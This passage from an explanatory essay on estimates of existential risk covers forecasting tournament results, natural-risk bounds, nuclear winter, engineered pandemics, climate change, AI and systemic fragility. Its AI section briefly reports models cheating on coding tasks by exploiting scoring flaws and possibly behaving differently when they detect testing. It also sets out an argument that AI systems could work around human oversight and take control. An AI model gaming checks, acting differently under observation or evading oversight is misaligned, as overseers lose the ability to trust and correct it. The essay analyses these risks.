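| AI experts, AI extinction | 3% | 0.24% |

The top fifth consisted of only 16 superforecasters and five AI experts. Superforecasters scored higher overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know one another.

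Another problem is that people often assume others think as they do. If participants did this, those whose views were close to the typical answer would score well whether or not that answer was right.

Trusting these scores anyway would mean lowering the estimate for AI a great deal, but it would not make AI a minor cause. Combining the best-scoring superforecasters' estimate for AI with the whole group's estimates for every other cause lowers AI's share of extinction risk from 81% to 49%. The best scorers also gave lower estimates for the other causes, so AI's share in their own forecasts is probably higher than 49%.

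### Who took part

About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That community has long regarded AI as a leading danger, so the experts' estimates may be high because of who signed up. Karger accepts that the experts were a convenience sample and that some were younger than people usually called experts, but points out that their estimates are close to those from earlier expert surveys.

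The selection could also work in the other direction, because experts who are very worried about a danger may prefer to spend their time reducing it rather than take part. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who did may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

Recruitment through effective altruism does not easily explain why AI dominates the estimates of extinction risk. The superforecasters had far fewer ties to the community than the experts did, yet AI makes up a larger share of the risk in their median estimates.

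Experts also dropped out far more often than superforecasters (51% versus 19%). One commenter suggested that joining a months-long debate about existential risk was a much stranger choice for an expert than for a habitual forecaster, so the experts who joined may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Karger thought the dropouts were a big problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, but not for the final estimates, because those who stayed barely changed their forecasts.

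### Reviews of the study

Karger and colleagues' article appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025. Two evaluators had already reviewed the longer working paper for The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes assessments of research, in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2* (2024). The Unjournal later asked the AI model Claude to compare their criticisms with the published article. The result, *Deep Analysis*, is unverified, so its details need some caution.

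By its account, the evaluators worried that showing participants earlier forecasts might have anchored their answers. They also questioned the choice of experts, the handling of dropouts and how the study combined forecasts, and objected that the confidence intervals did not capture the real uncertainty. The criticism of the intervals seems right. One reader noticed that the upper end of the superforecasters' interval for total extinction risk was only twice the lower end. Another explained that the interval is for the median and does not reflect how unsure each forecaster was. It also does not allow for the forecasters all being wrong in the same direction.

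The authors did not reply to the evaluators in writing, and the published article contains no new analysis of dropouts or statistical inference. It does discuss the Delphi method, in which experts revise their forecasts anonymously over several rounds. The authors let participants see who held which view, and concede that this "may have been a mistake" because people change their minds more easily in private.

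### The questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups was not statistically significant.

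Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The next table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Of the benchmarks, MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

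| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results reflect AI improving faster than most people expected, so they aren't independent tests. Multiplying the ratios as if they were would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The averages favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1, which is probably nearer the weight this evidence deserves.

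Both groups expected climate technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. If the experts tend to expect fast technological change in general, that would explain why they did better than the superforecasters on AI and worse on climate.

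Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and one extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not beat extending the trend.

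The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of risk by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero.

### From two years to eighty

Superforecasters built their records mostly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. There are enough of these questions to check whether events a forecaster rates at 20% happen about a fifth of the time. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, an article by a data scientist, points out that nobody can do this for extinction, because it can happen only once. Readers can compare how a forecaster ranks the dangers, but they can't test whether the probabilities are right.

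Even waiting until 2100 would settle very little. Nobody could score the forecasts if humanity had gone extinct, and survival would be weak evidence because both groups thought it very likely. Suppose someone today thinks the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are equally likely to be the correct risk of extinction from AI. If humanity survives, that person should move from 50% to only 50.7% in favour of the superforecasters' figure.

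Short-run results are a poor test of long-run forecasts, because people with very different views of the long run often make similar forecasts for the next few years. Karger observed that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its start. The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the consequences of capable AI. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. A forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about how the economy, regulators and AI developers will respond.

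Long-range forecasters have hardly any track record to study. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review in which Luke Muehlhauser found no good data on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long ranges. The tournament will provide some data in 2030, when its next large set of questions resolves. On one of these questions, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts gave 9%.

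### Superforecasters or experts

The main reason to give the superforecasters more weight is that they have a record of accuracy, which most of the experts lack. The superforecasters may also be less prone to groupthink, and many experts probably chose their field because they already thought the danger was serious.

The case for the experts is strongest on AI, where the subject is changing quickly and their forecasts have so far been less wrong than the superforecasters'. McCluskey reported that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. But McCluskey, who like every participant saw only a small part of the tournament, also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Good forecasters do not always give low estimates, either. One commenter pointed out that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the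 forecasting site Metaculus, both with strong recent records, put the risk of an AI catastrophe or extinction higher than the average superforecaster did.

The true risk may not lie between the two groups' estimates, so a compromise could still be wrong. Both estimates would be too high if people cannot tell a 1% chance from one in a million, or too low if the dangers are so new that experience is misleading. After reading the results, Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%, which is still far above either group's.

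Karger advises trying both sets of estimates to see whether the decision changes. Someone who wants to work on the most likely cause of extinction would choose AI either way, but for someone who wants to prevent any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, the choice between AI and nuclear weapons depends on which group's estimates they use. The decision can also change when it depends on the size of the risk. The economist Matt Clancy studied whether the benefits of scientific research outweigh its dangers, and found that the results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

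## The evidence on each cause

Good evidence about the dangers themselves would make it easier to choose between the superforecasters' estimates and the experts'. The amount of evidence varies greatly by cause. Humans have lived with asteroids and volcanoes for their entire history, but have never lived alongside an AI system more capable than they are.

### Natural risks

The length of time humans have survived limits how high the extinction risk from nature can be. Ord gave a simple version of this argument in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity each century, the chance of surviving that long would be about 2 in a billion.

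Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned this argument into a formal bound. They assumed a constant annual rate of natural extinction, *μ*, which makes the chance of surviving for *t* years

*P* = e^(−*μt*)

They then looked for extinction rates that would have made human survival until now very unlikely. Over 200,000 years, the chance of survival is 10% when *μ* is 2.3 divided by 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year, and lower at any higher rate. If the rate varied over time, the same calculation limits its average.

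| Length of the record | Annual risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving that long | Annual risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, Ethiopian fossils) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, Moroccan fossils) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 is about 0.11% a century, and 1 in 870,000 is about 0.011%. The superforecasters' estimates for natural causes, including natural pathogens, total 0.006% by 2100, below both figures.

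One objection is that a species can do this calculation only if it has survived long enough to invent fossil dating. If that always takes a very long time, every species that does the calculation will find a long record of survival, however dangerous nature is.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models of how long a species takes to develop science. If science can arrive by chance at any time, the bias is small. On a very dangerous planet, the few species that developed science before dying out would mostly have done so unusually early, so they would have a short survival record. Suppose extinction typically comes within 1,000 years and science takes a million years on average. Those few species would typically develop science after about 1,000 years, not 200,000. In this model, correcting for the bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two.

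The objection succeeds if science takes a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years to develop, because then every observer has a survival record at least that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed period implausible. People in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is some evidence that the period was not fixed, although those people were still very far from being able to date fossils. The bounds also fit the fossil record of other species, which does not depend on human survival. The median human-like species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years.

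Few natural events could kill everyone. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that some researchers think people would survive even an impact like that of the 10 km asteroid that probably wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Very large volcanic eruptions are much more common. By one estimate they happen once every 17,000 years. Humans have survived for much longer than that, so most of these eruptions cannot be deadly enough to end the species. The most severe eruption of the past 2 million years happened at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

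The bound applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Seth Baum's objection that the bound ignores how natural threats might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. A government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack, for example, or air travel might spread a disease that would once have stayed local. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this, but point out that for a natural disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction each year, modern conditions would have to multiply the natural risk by at least 14, and by 870 on the tightest bound.

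Humanity's 200,000-year survival record also sets no upper limit on the risk that civilisation collapses and never recovers, because civilisation did not exist for nearly all of that time.

### Nuclear war

Countries have used nuclear weapons in war in one year out of about 80, which suggests a rate of a little over 1% a year. In January 2024, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 29% chance of another such use before 2050, or about 1.3% a year. Near misses are harder to turn into a rate. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". New START, the last treaty capping the largest arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor in prospect (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026, *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*). Nine countries now hold roughly 12,000 nuclear weapons.

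In a large nuclear war, hunger could kill many more people than the explosions. Burning cities would release soot. If the soot rose into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out, it would block sunlight for years, and the cold and drought would ruin harvests around the world. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) combined climate simulations with models of crops, fisheries and livestock to estimate how many people would go without food.

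| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes (India and Pakistan) | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes (India and Pakistan, larger weapons) | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes (United States, Russia and others) | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Xia and colleagues used the population of 2010, so the last figure is about four-fifths of everyone alive that year. In that scenario, crops would provide around 90% fewer calories three to four years after the war.

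These figures depend heavily on what people do with the remaining food. As *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* points out, Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade would stop. If countries instead shared food equally, wasted none and ate all the crops they now feed to animals, there would be enough for everyone in the 47-million-tonne case. Some places would also fare much better than others. Even with 150 million tonnes of soot, Australia could still grow enough wheat to feed its people.

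Other models give broadly similar results when researchers start with the same amount of soot. The crop study described in PreventionWeb's *Simulating the unthinkable* estimates maize losses of 7% after a regional war and 80% after a global one. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a 2026 simulation by an Exeter team of a regional war on that border. The Northern Hemisphere would cool by about 1°C in the first year, and Russia by about 5°C, and the climate effects would last around six years.

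The main dispute is about how much soot a nuclear war would send into the upper atmosphere. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that most studies agree large amounts there would cause severe cooling. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect that much soot to reach the upper atmosphere, while those at the US nuclear weapons laboratories generally do not. Vasco Grilo, a contractor for a charity that works on feeding people after global disasters, converted results from the two sides into soot per kiloton of explosive power and found that they differed by a factor of nearly 70.

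Ross attributes the split largely to institutional interests, because nuclear winter would make a first strike dangerous even for the country that launched it. This may explain why the two groups rarely work together, but it does not show which is right about soot.

The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did not settle the question either. The committee reviewed existing research, ran no models of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It found the most uncertainty in how cities would burn and how societies would respond. Its largest baseline scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number behind the 5.3 billion figure, but the committee warned that a real war could involve many more or many fewer. Robock and colleagues think current models probably underestimate the harm because the models leave out fallout, damage to the ozone layer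 and the loss of fertiliser, transport and labour. Grilo thinks the models overestimate famine because they also leave out foreign aid, new cropland and emergency foods such as seaweed.

### Why estimates of nuclear extinction differ by a factor of 12 million

The nuclear experts in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, which is about 7 in 100,000 a year. Grilo puts it at about 6 in a trillion a year, roughly 12 million times lower.

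Grilo combined two estimates. The first multiplies three numbers:

- 1.31%, the annual chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war;
- 4.22%, the chance that the world would then produce too little food for everyone;
- 1 in a million, the chance that such a shortage would end in extinction.

The result is about 5.5 in 10 billion a year. Most of the gap between this and the experts' figure comes from the third number, the share of these food shortages that end in extinction. If the first two numbers are right, that share would have to be about 13% to reach the experts' figure, which seems far too high if countries like Australia could still feed themselves.

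But the one-in-a-million figure has little support either. Grilo took it from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. That gives the chance of extinction in an ordinary year, not during a worldwide famine. Luke Oman, who co-authored a 2007 study of nuclear winter, guessed that the chance of extinction after 150 million tonnes of soot would be between 0.001% and 0.01%. Applying 0.01% to every food shortage gives a risk of about 0.0004% by 2100, still less than a thousandth of the experts' figure.

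Grilo's second estimate, based on deaths in past wars, is only about 6 in 100 trillion a year. It depends on the curve used to extend the data to wars much larger than any in history. With a power law, in which the chance of ever larger wars falls off slowly, a war has a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least 8 billion people. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Grilo argues that this greatly overestimates the risk, because the chance of extreme events usually starts to fall faster at some point. If a war starts every year or two, the power law gives a yearly risk billions of times higher than Grilo's estimate. No past war has been deadly enough to show which curve is right.

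Grilo's answer is also lower because it combines the two estimates using their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which gives a very low estimate a lot of influence. The ordinary average would be nearly 50 times higher. It is also hard to be confident enough in any model to justify such a small number. Someone who sees just a 1% chance that the true risk is one in a million a year should put the risk at at least one in 100 million a year, over 1,000 times Grilo's figure. Grilo replies that models which predict a high risk deserve little weight because they conflict with the history of war.

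The evidence seems to support a risk well below the experts' figure but isn't good enough to support one as low as Grilo's. An answer quoted in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* puts the direct risk by 2100 far enough below 0.1% that the main reasons to prevent a nuclear war are the deaths and disruption it would cause.

Whether nuclear weapons are a greater extinction risk than nature also depends on the chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supposed that this chance was 0.1%. With Kennedy's odds of war, which were at least 1 in 3, the extinction risk in 1962 alone was then at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. If the chance that a war would kill everyone were instead one in a million, odds of 1 in 3 would give a risk of 1 in 3 million, which is below even their tightest bound.

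### Engineered pandemics

No attack with an engineered pathogen has caused a pandemic, so the evidence on likelihood comes from weapons programmes, failed attempts and accidents. Several leading states once ran large biological weapons programmes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make an anthrax weapon and killed people with a nerve agent. Accidents happen even in secure laboratories. In 2007 the foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a British research facility through a badly maintained pipe, and it escaped again two weeks after the repairs. But deliberate attacks have been very rare, which suggests few groups have both the wish and the ability to carry one out.

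Ord rated engineered pandemics as far more dangerous than natural ones, and said in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues that the main reason is intent. Evolution favours pathogens that spread, and they kill their hosts only when that helps them spread, but a military or a cult could try to design one that kills as many people as possible. Ord thought accidents with pathogens modified for research added much less to the risk, because these pathogens are not very different from wild ones.

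To cause extinction, which the tournament defined as leaving fewer than 5,000 survivors, a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity. The Zaire strain of Ebola kills up to about 90% of the people it infects. A disease that infected everyone and killed 90% of them would leave around 800 million people alive, and one that killed 99.99% would still leave 800,000. To kill enough people to cause extinction, a pathogen would have to reach remote islands and isolated communities, work in every climate, and overcome any natural immunity.

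These requirements may conflict. A very deadly disease tends to make people ill quickly, so they have less time to infect others and are easier to quarantine. By 2012, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed around 60% of people with known infections. That year, Ron Fouchier's team altered it so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. None of the six ferrets that caught it this way died, and it spread less well than the 2009 pandemic flu. To find out whether a new pathogen could kill almost everyone, its designer would also need to test it on many people without attracting attention. States have little reason to try, because such a weapon would probably kill their own citizens too.

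Some of these objections are weaker against an attacker who combines several pathogens or designs one to spread silently. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "stealth" scenario, in which an agent with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before anyone becomes ill. Quarantine would then come too late. Better biotechnology also helps defenders, who far outnumber attackers, but they would need to find a treatment and deliver it before the disease had finished spreading. People weigh these considerations and reach very different conclusions. James Fodor estimates the extinction risk at 0.0002%, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, call it "extremely low" but do not rule it out.

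The limits that apply to ordinary pathogens might not apply to mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making one. They argued that immune systems in people, animals and plants would probably fail to stop it, and that the predators of ordinary bacteria would be unable to eat it. It might therefore spread through the environment and infect people without passing from person to person. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so the warning is based on what biologists know about ordinary bacteria and immune systems.

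It is also unclear how much AI helps people without training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. Access to mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is some evidence that practical skill was still a barrier for beginners. But the trial did not test trained biologists, who are more likely to be able to make a new pathogen, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

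### Climate change

Some further warming is certain, but the amount is uncertain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) now considers it likely that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C. This range is narrower than the IPCC's previous one, and the most extreme outcomes now seem less likely. Before the revision, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cited a rough 2009 guess of a 1% chance of 20°C of warming, which would make most of the Earth too hot for people.

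Very high temperatures remain possible if people keep burning fossil fuels. According to Wiblin and colleagues, burning all the fuel that people are confident they can reach would warm the planet by 9 to 13°C by 2300. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a model in which low clouds break up once carbon dioxide reaches 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's level, and their loss adds another 8°C. The modellers stressed how uncertain this was.

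Climate change could kill a very large number of people through droughts, floods, heat and failed harvests, but it is much harder to see how it would kill everyone. Warming takes decades or centuries, so people have time to move and adapt, and some regions would remain habitable in most scenarios. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both conclude that the direct risk of extinction is very low. Ord found research suggesting that no amount of carbon dioxide could make the oceans boil away as they may have done on Venus. Scientists were less sure about a "moist greenhouse", which might warm the planet by around 40°C, but they thought it was also unlikely.

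Kemp and colleagues (2022) object that researchers have left the worst cases "dangerously unexplored", including the chance that warming would make other disasters more likely or more severe. They show that the low estimate of direct extinction risk rests on too little research, but this is not evidence that the risk is high. Important open questions include how much methane thawing permafrost will release and whether some parts of the climate system have tipping points beyond which they keep changing on their own.

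### Artificial intelligence

AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so the case for a high estimate depends mainly on an argument with four steps:

1. Developers will build AI systems that are better than humans at planning and at almost all other mental work.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that their developers did not intend, because training rewards behaviour, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour during training.
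3. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so these systems will tend to work around human oversight.
4. At least one of them will be capable enough to succeed, and people will permanently lose control.

An AI system could cause human extinction without being hostile to people. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a system that is indifferent to human survival and alters the Earth's environment on a large scale for some other purpose. Such a system could also respond to whatever survivors did, which a virus or a nuclear winter cannot. This may be why the superforecasters' medians imply that AI catastrophes are much more likely than nuclear or biological ones to kill nearly everyone. Modern humans probably drove some other human species to extinction, which is a loose precedent.

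Tests of existing models support the second step better than the last two. AI companies and outside evaluators have found that leading models sometimes cheat on coding tasks, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the problem. These results show that developers do not yet fully control how their models behave, although cheating on a coding task is much less serious than seizing power. Good behaviour in tests is hard to interpret, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and might behave differently otherwise.

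Critics can reject any of the steps. AI researchers have a history of overestimating progress, notably in the 1960s and 1980s, although recent forecasts have more often been too cautious. Developers may also notice unintended goals in weaker systems and learn to prevent them before anyone builds a system capable of taking control. They are less likely to succeed if they are in a hurry or if systems learn to hide those goals. Even a very intelligent system would need some physical means of killing or controlling billions of people, many of whom would resist.

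Another objection is that an argument with several steps can seem more convincing than it is. If each of the four steps had a 60% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have only a 13% chance. That is still higher than Ord's estimate of 10%, but with 30% for each step the result falls below 1%. No experiment or historical record can yet show which result is closer to the truth. AI researchers are also divided. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad.

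Grilo tried to avoid the argument by starting from how often species die out. A typical mammal species has about a one-in-a-million chance of going extinct each year, and Grilo treats advanced AI as something like a new competing species. Grilo then used judgement to raise the figure to one in 100,000, which is about 100 times below the annual rate implied by Ord's estimate. But typical mammals don't face competitors that can outthink humans, so their extinction rate is weak evidence about AI, and Grilo's estimate depends mostly on the adjustment.

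### How the kind of evidence affects concentration

The evidence on natural risks is mostly historical. For nuclear war and climate change, scientists have physical models of the damage, but they must rely on judgement to estimate the chance that nobody would survive. History shows what natural pandemics can do, but the case that an engineered one could kill everyone is mostly argument. The case that AI poses an existential risk is also mostly argument, though experiments give some support to its early steps.

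Human-made dangers occasionally have a historical record too. Some people feared that particle colliders might create something that would destroy the Earth, but cosmic rays have been colliding at much higher energies throughout the planet's history without doing so. This is some evidence that the experiments are safe. No similar record exists for AI or engineered pathogens.

The causes with the highest estimates therefore have the weakest evidence. In Ord's table, AI, engineered pandemics, and the "other" and "unforeseen" categories make up about 98% of the sum. This may be because evidence tends to lower estimates. Humanity's long survival rules out a high natural risk, and better climate science has made the worst outcomes look less likely. If the estimates for AI and engineered pandemics are high partly because nobody has been able to study them in the same way, the true risk may be spread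 more evenly across causes than the estimates suggest.

Only a very large correction would remove AI from first place. Dividing those four lines by 10, and leaving the rest of Ord's table unchanged, lowers AI's share from 53% to 46% and raises the effective number of causes from 2.9 to 3.7. Dividing them by 100 brings AI level with nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, at about 20% each, and raises the effective number to 6.

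Ord's figures for nuclear war and climate change also include a guess about whether anyone would survive, so someone sceptical enough to divide the AI estimate by 100 might want to lower these too. Grilo's annual estimate for AI is about one-hundredth of Ord's, but still 1.7 million times Grilo's estimate for nuclear war. By Grilo's figures, AI accounts for almost all of the combined extinction risk from AI and nuclear war.

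## Risks that act through one another

Ord's table and the tournament's questions list each danger separately, which makes it easy to calculate each one's share of the total. Some researchers think such a list misdescribes the danger. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, a review of research on how global systems fail, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) object that early work often treated the risk as if it depended only on the hazard, such as an asteroid or a virus, when it also depends on how well the world copes. The same virus will kill more people in a world with busy air routes and overstretched hospitals.

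### Resilient or fragile

If global systems are resilient, Rozendal writes, only extreme events could cause a collapse, and people should work on preventing those events. If the systems are fragile, a moderate shock could be enough, and strengthening the systems themselves would make more sense. Apparent stability is a poor guide to which is true, since the financial system looked stable before it suddenly failed in 2008.

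The risk of collapse depends heavily on how likely moderate shocks are to cause one, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an extreme shock each century, and a 50% chance that such a shock causes a collapse, for a risk of 0.5%. Suppose there are also ten moderate shocks each century. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a collapse, together they add only 0.01%. At 1 in 100 each, they add nearly 10%, and extreme shocks account for only a small part of the total risk. Even in this more fragile case, the world would have about a 90% chance of avoiding collapse for a century, so a century without one would be only weak evidence about which case we are in.

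The world may also be resilient to small shocks but fragile to large ones. A country with a failed harvest can import food, but the same trade links can spread a shortage. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties the ladders together, each is less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all will. They think the world has become more like the tied ladders, because trade and travel have grown, food production relies on a few staple grains, and most people now depend on technology that nobody fully understands.

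### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim goes further in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, proposing that if technological development continues indefinitely, civilisation will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. The idea builds on Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which concerns technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. Manheim argues that harmless inventions could also bring civilisation down as they accumulate and come to depend on one another.

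A simple model shows how this could happen. If a system needs all *N* of its parts, and part *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the chance that the system fails is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ)

A system that needs every part to work has about a 3% chance of failing if it has three parts, each with a 1% chance of failing. With 100 such parts, the chance rises to 63%. Farms once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow from their neighbours, but a modern farm may need satellite positioning, computer chips and remote servers.

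Backups change the result completely. If each of the 100 parts had an independent backup that was just as reliable, the chance of failure would fall from 63% to 1%. The hypothesis therefore depends on backups being absent, or failing at the same time as the parts they replace. Manheim gives three conditions for fragile systems to cause a collapse:

- people cannot return to simpler technology, because the old equipment and skills have gone;
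- failures are rare enough for systems to become far too complex to replace before one happens;
- failures spread from one system to the next, or many systems depend on the same weak point.

The evidence is strongest for shared weak points. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. A study of firms in several industries found that 12% to 13% of their direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the chain. Manheim also argues that firms are likely to spend too little on protection, because a firm can lose no more than its own business and has little reason to pay for reliability that mostly benefits others. Moderate spending on safety could even make a collapse worse, by preventing the small failures that would have exposed a weakness while the system was still simple.

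These examples are far less serious than the end of civilisation, since people need food in a way that carmakers don't need metallic paint. Manheim thinks the risk is probably not critical yet, and accepts that the hypothesis would be wrong if new technology made all critical systems more robust, if people became rich enough to afford plenty of spare capacity, or if engineers could find weaknesses before they caused failures. Computer networks are already fairly robust because engineers designed them to be. The hypothesis also doesn't include a time frame. Collapse could be almost certain eventually and still very unlikely this century, so the hypothesis provides no figure to compare with Ord's.

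### Sorting catastrophes by what they break

*Classifying global catastrophic risks*, by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, sorts disasters by the critical systems they damage, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. For example, an asteroid impact could damage the food system by raising dust that spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight. The impact would become a catastrophe if nobody could deflect the asteroid or feed people afterwards.

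A supervolcano or a nuclear war could cause famine in the same way, so a method of producing food with little sunlight would help against all three. The classification also separates disasters that a list of causes would group together. A pandemic that began because governments spent too little on monitoring animal diseases would need a different remedy from one that began with a laboratory accident.

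Grouping dangers like this hardly changes how concentrated Ord's estimates are, because nuclear war, supervolcanoes and asteroids together make up less than 0.6% of their sum, most of it from nuclear war. Avin and colleagues themselves warn that a remedy for several dangers does not automatically deserve priority, since its cost and the chance of each disaster also matter.

### Risk factors

Ord also accounts for risk factors, which are conditions that raise existential risk mainly by making other catastrophes more likely or worse. Ord measures a factor by how much the total risk would fall if it disappeared. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord guessed that eliminating the chance of great-power war this century would lower existential risk by about a tenth. With a total risk of 1 in 6, that is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times the figure for nuclear war in Ord's table.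 The estimate for great-power war is so much larger because such a war also makes countries less willing to cooperate and more willing to build dangerous weapons.

The forum author poppinfresh (2022) gave a more detailed estimate in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, putting the existential risk from great-power war by 2100 at 1% to 2%. Poppinfresh attributed more than 99% of that risk to weapons that do not exist yet, which might involve AI or biotechnology. If a war occurred, poppinfresh estimated a 30% to 70% chance that someone would use such weapons, and a 0.5% to 25% chance that their use would lead to existential catastrophe.

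The result is close to Ord's, but this is weak confirmation because both are largely guesses and poppinfresh knew Ord's figure. Several academics poppinfresh consulted disliked the model because it left out feedback, such as new weapons making countries more afraid of one another and so more likely to fight. poppinfresh agreed this was a gap.

### Counting a catastrophe with several causes

If most of the danger from war comes from future weapons, the same risk could appear under war in one forecast and under AI or engineered pandemics in another. Suppose the total existential risk over some period is 10%, made up of these illustrative figures:

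- 4% from AI alone;
- 2% from engineered pandemics alone;
- 1% from war alone;
- 1% from everything else;
- 2% from a war in which one side releases a pathogen designed by AI.

The last 2% could go under any of three headings. The table shows each cause's share of the total under different rules.

| Rule for the mixed case | AI | Pandemics | War | Everything else | Effective number of causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
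| Count it under AI | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Count it under pandemics | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 2.9 |
| Count it under war | 40% | 20% | 30% | 10% | 3.3 |
| Divide it equally | 47% | 27% | 17% | 10% | 3.1 |
| Count the fall in risk if the cause disappeared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 10% | – |

AI's share of the risk depends on how forecasters classify a catastrophe that involves both AI and a pandemic. Its share is 60% if they count that case under AI, and 40% if they count it under pandemics, which makes AI and pandemics tie as the largest cause. Their forecasts of what will happen are the same either way.

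The last row uses Ord's test for risk factors. Its figures add up to 140% because they count the mixed catastrophe in full under each of its three causes: AI, a pathogen and a war. The catastrophe needs all three, so removing any one prevents it. The figures are useful for comparing the benefits of removing different causes, but they can't give an effective number of causes because they aren't shares of a whole.

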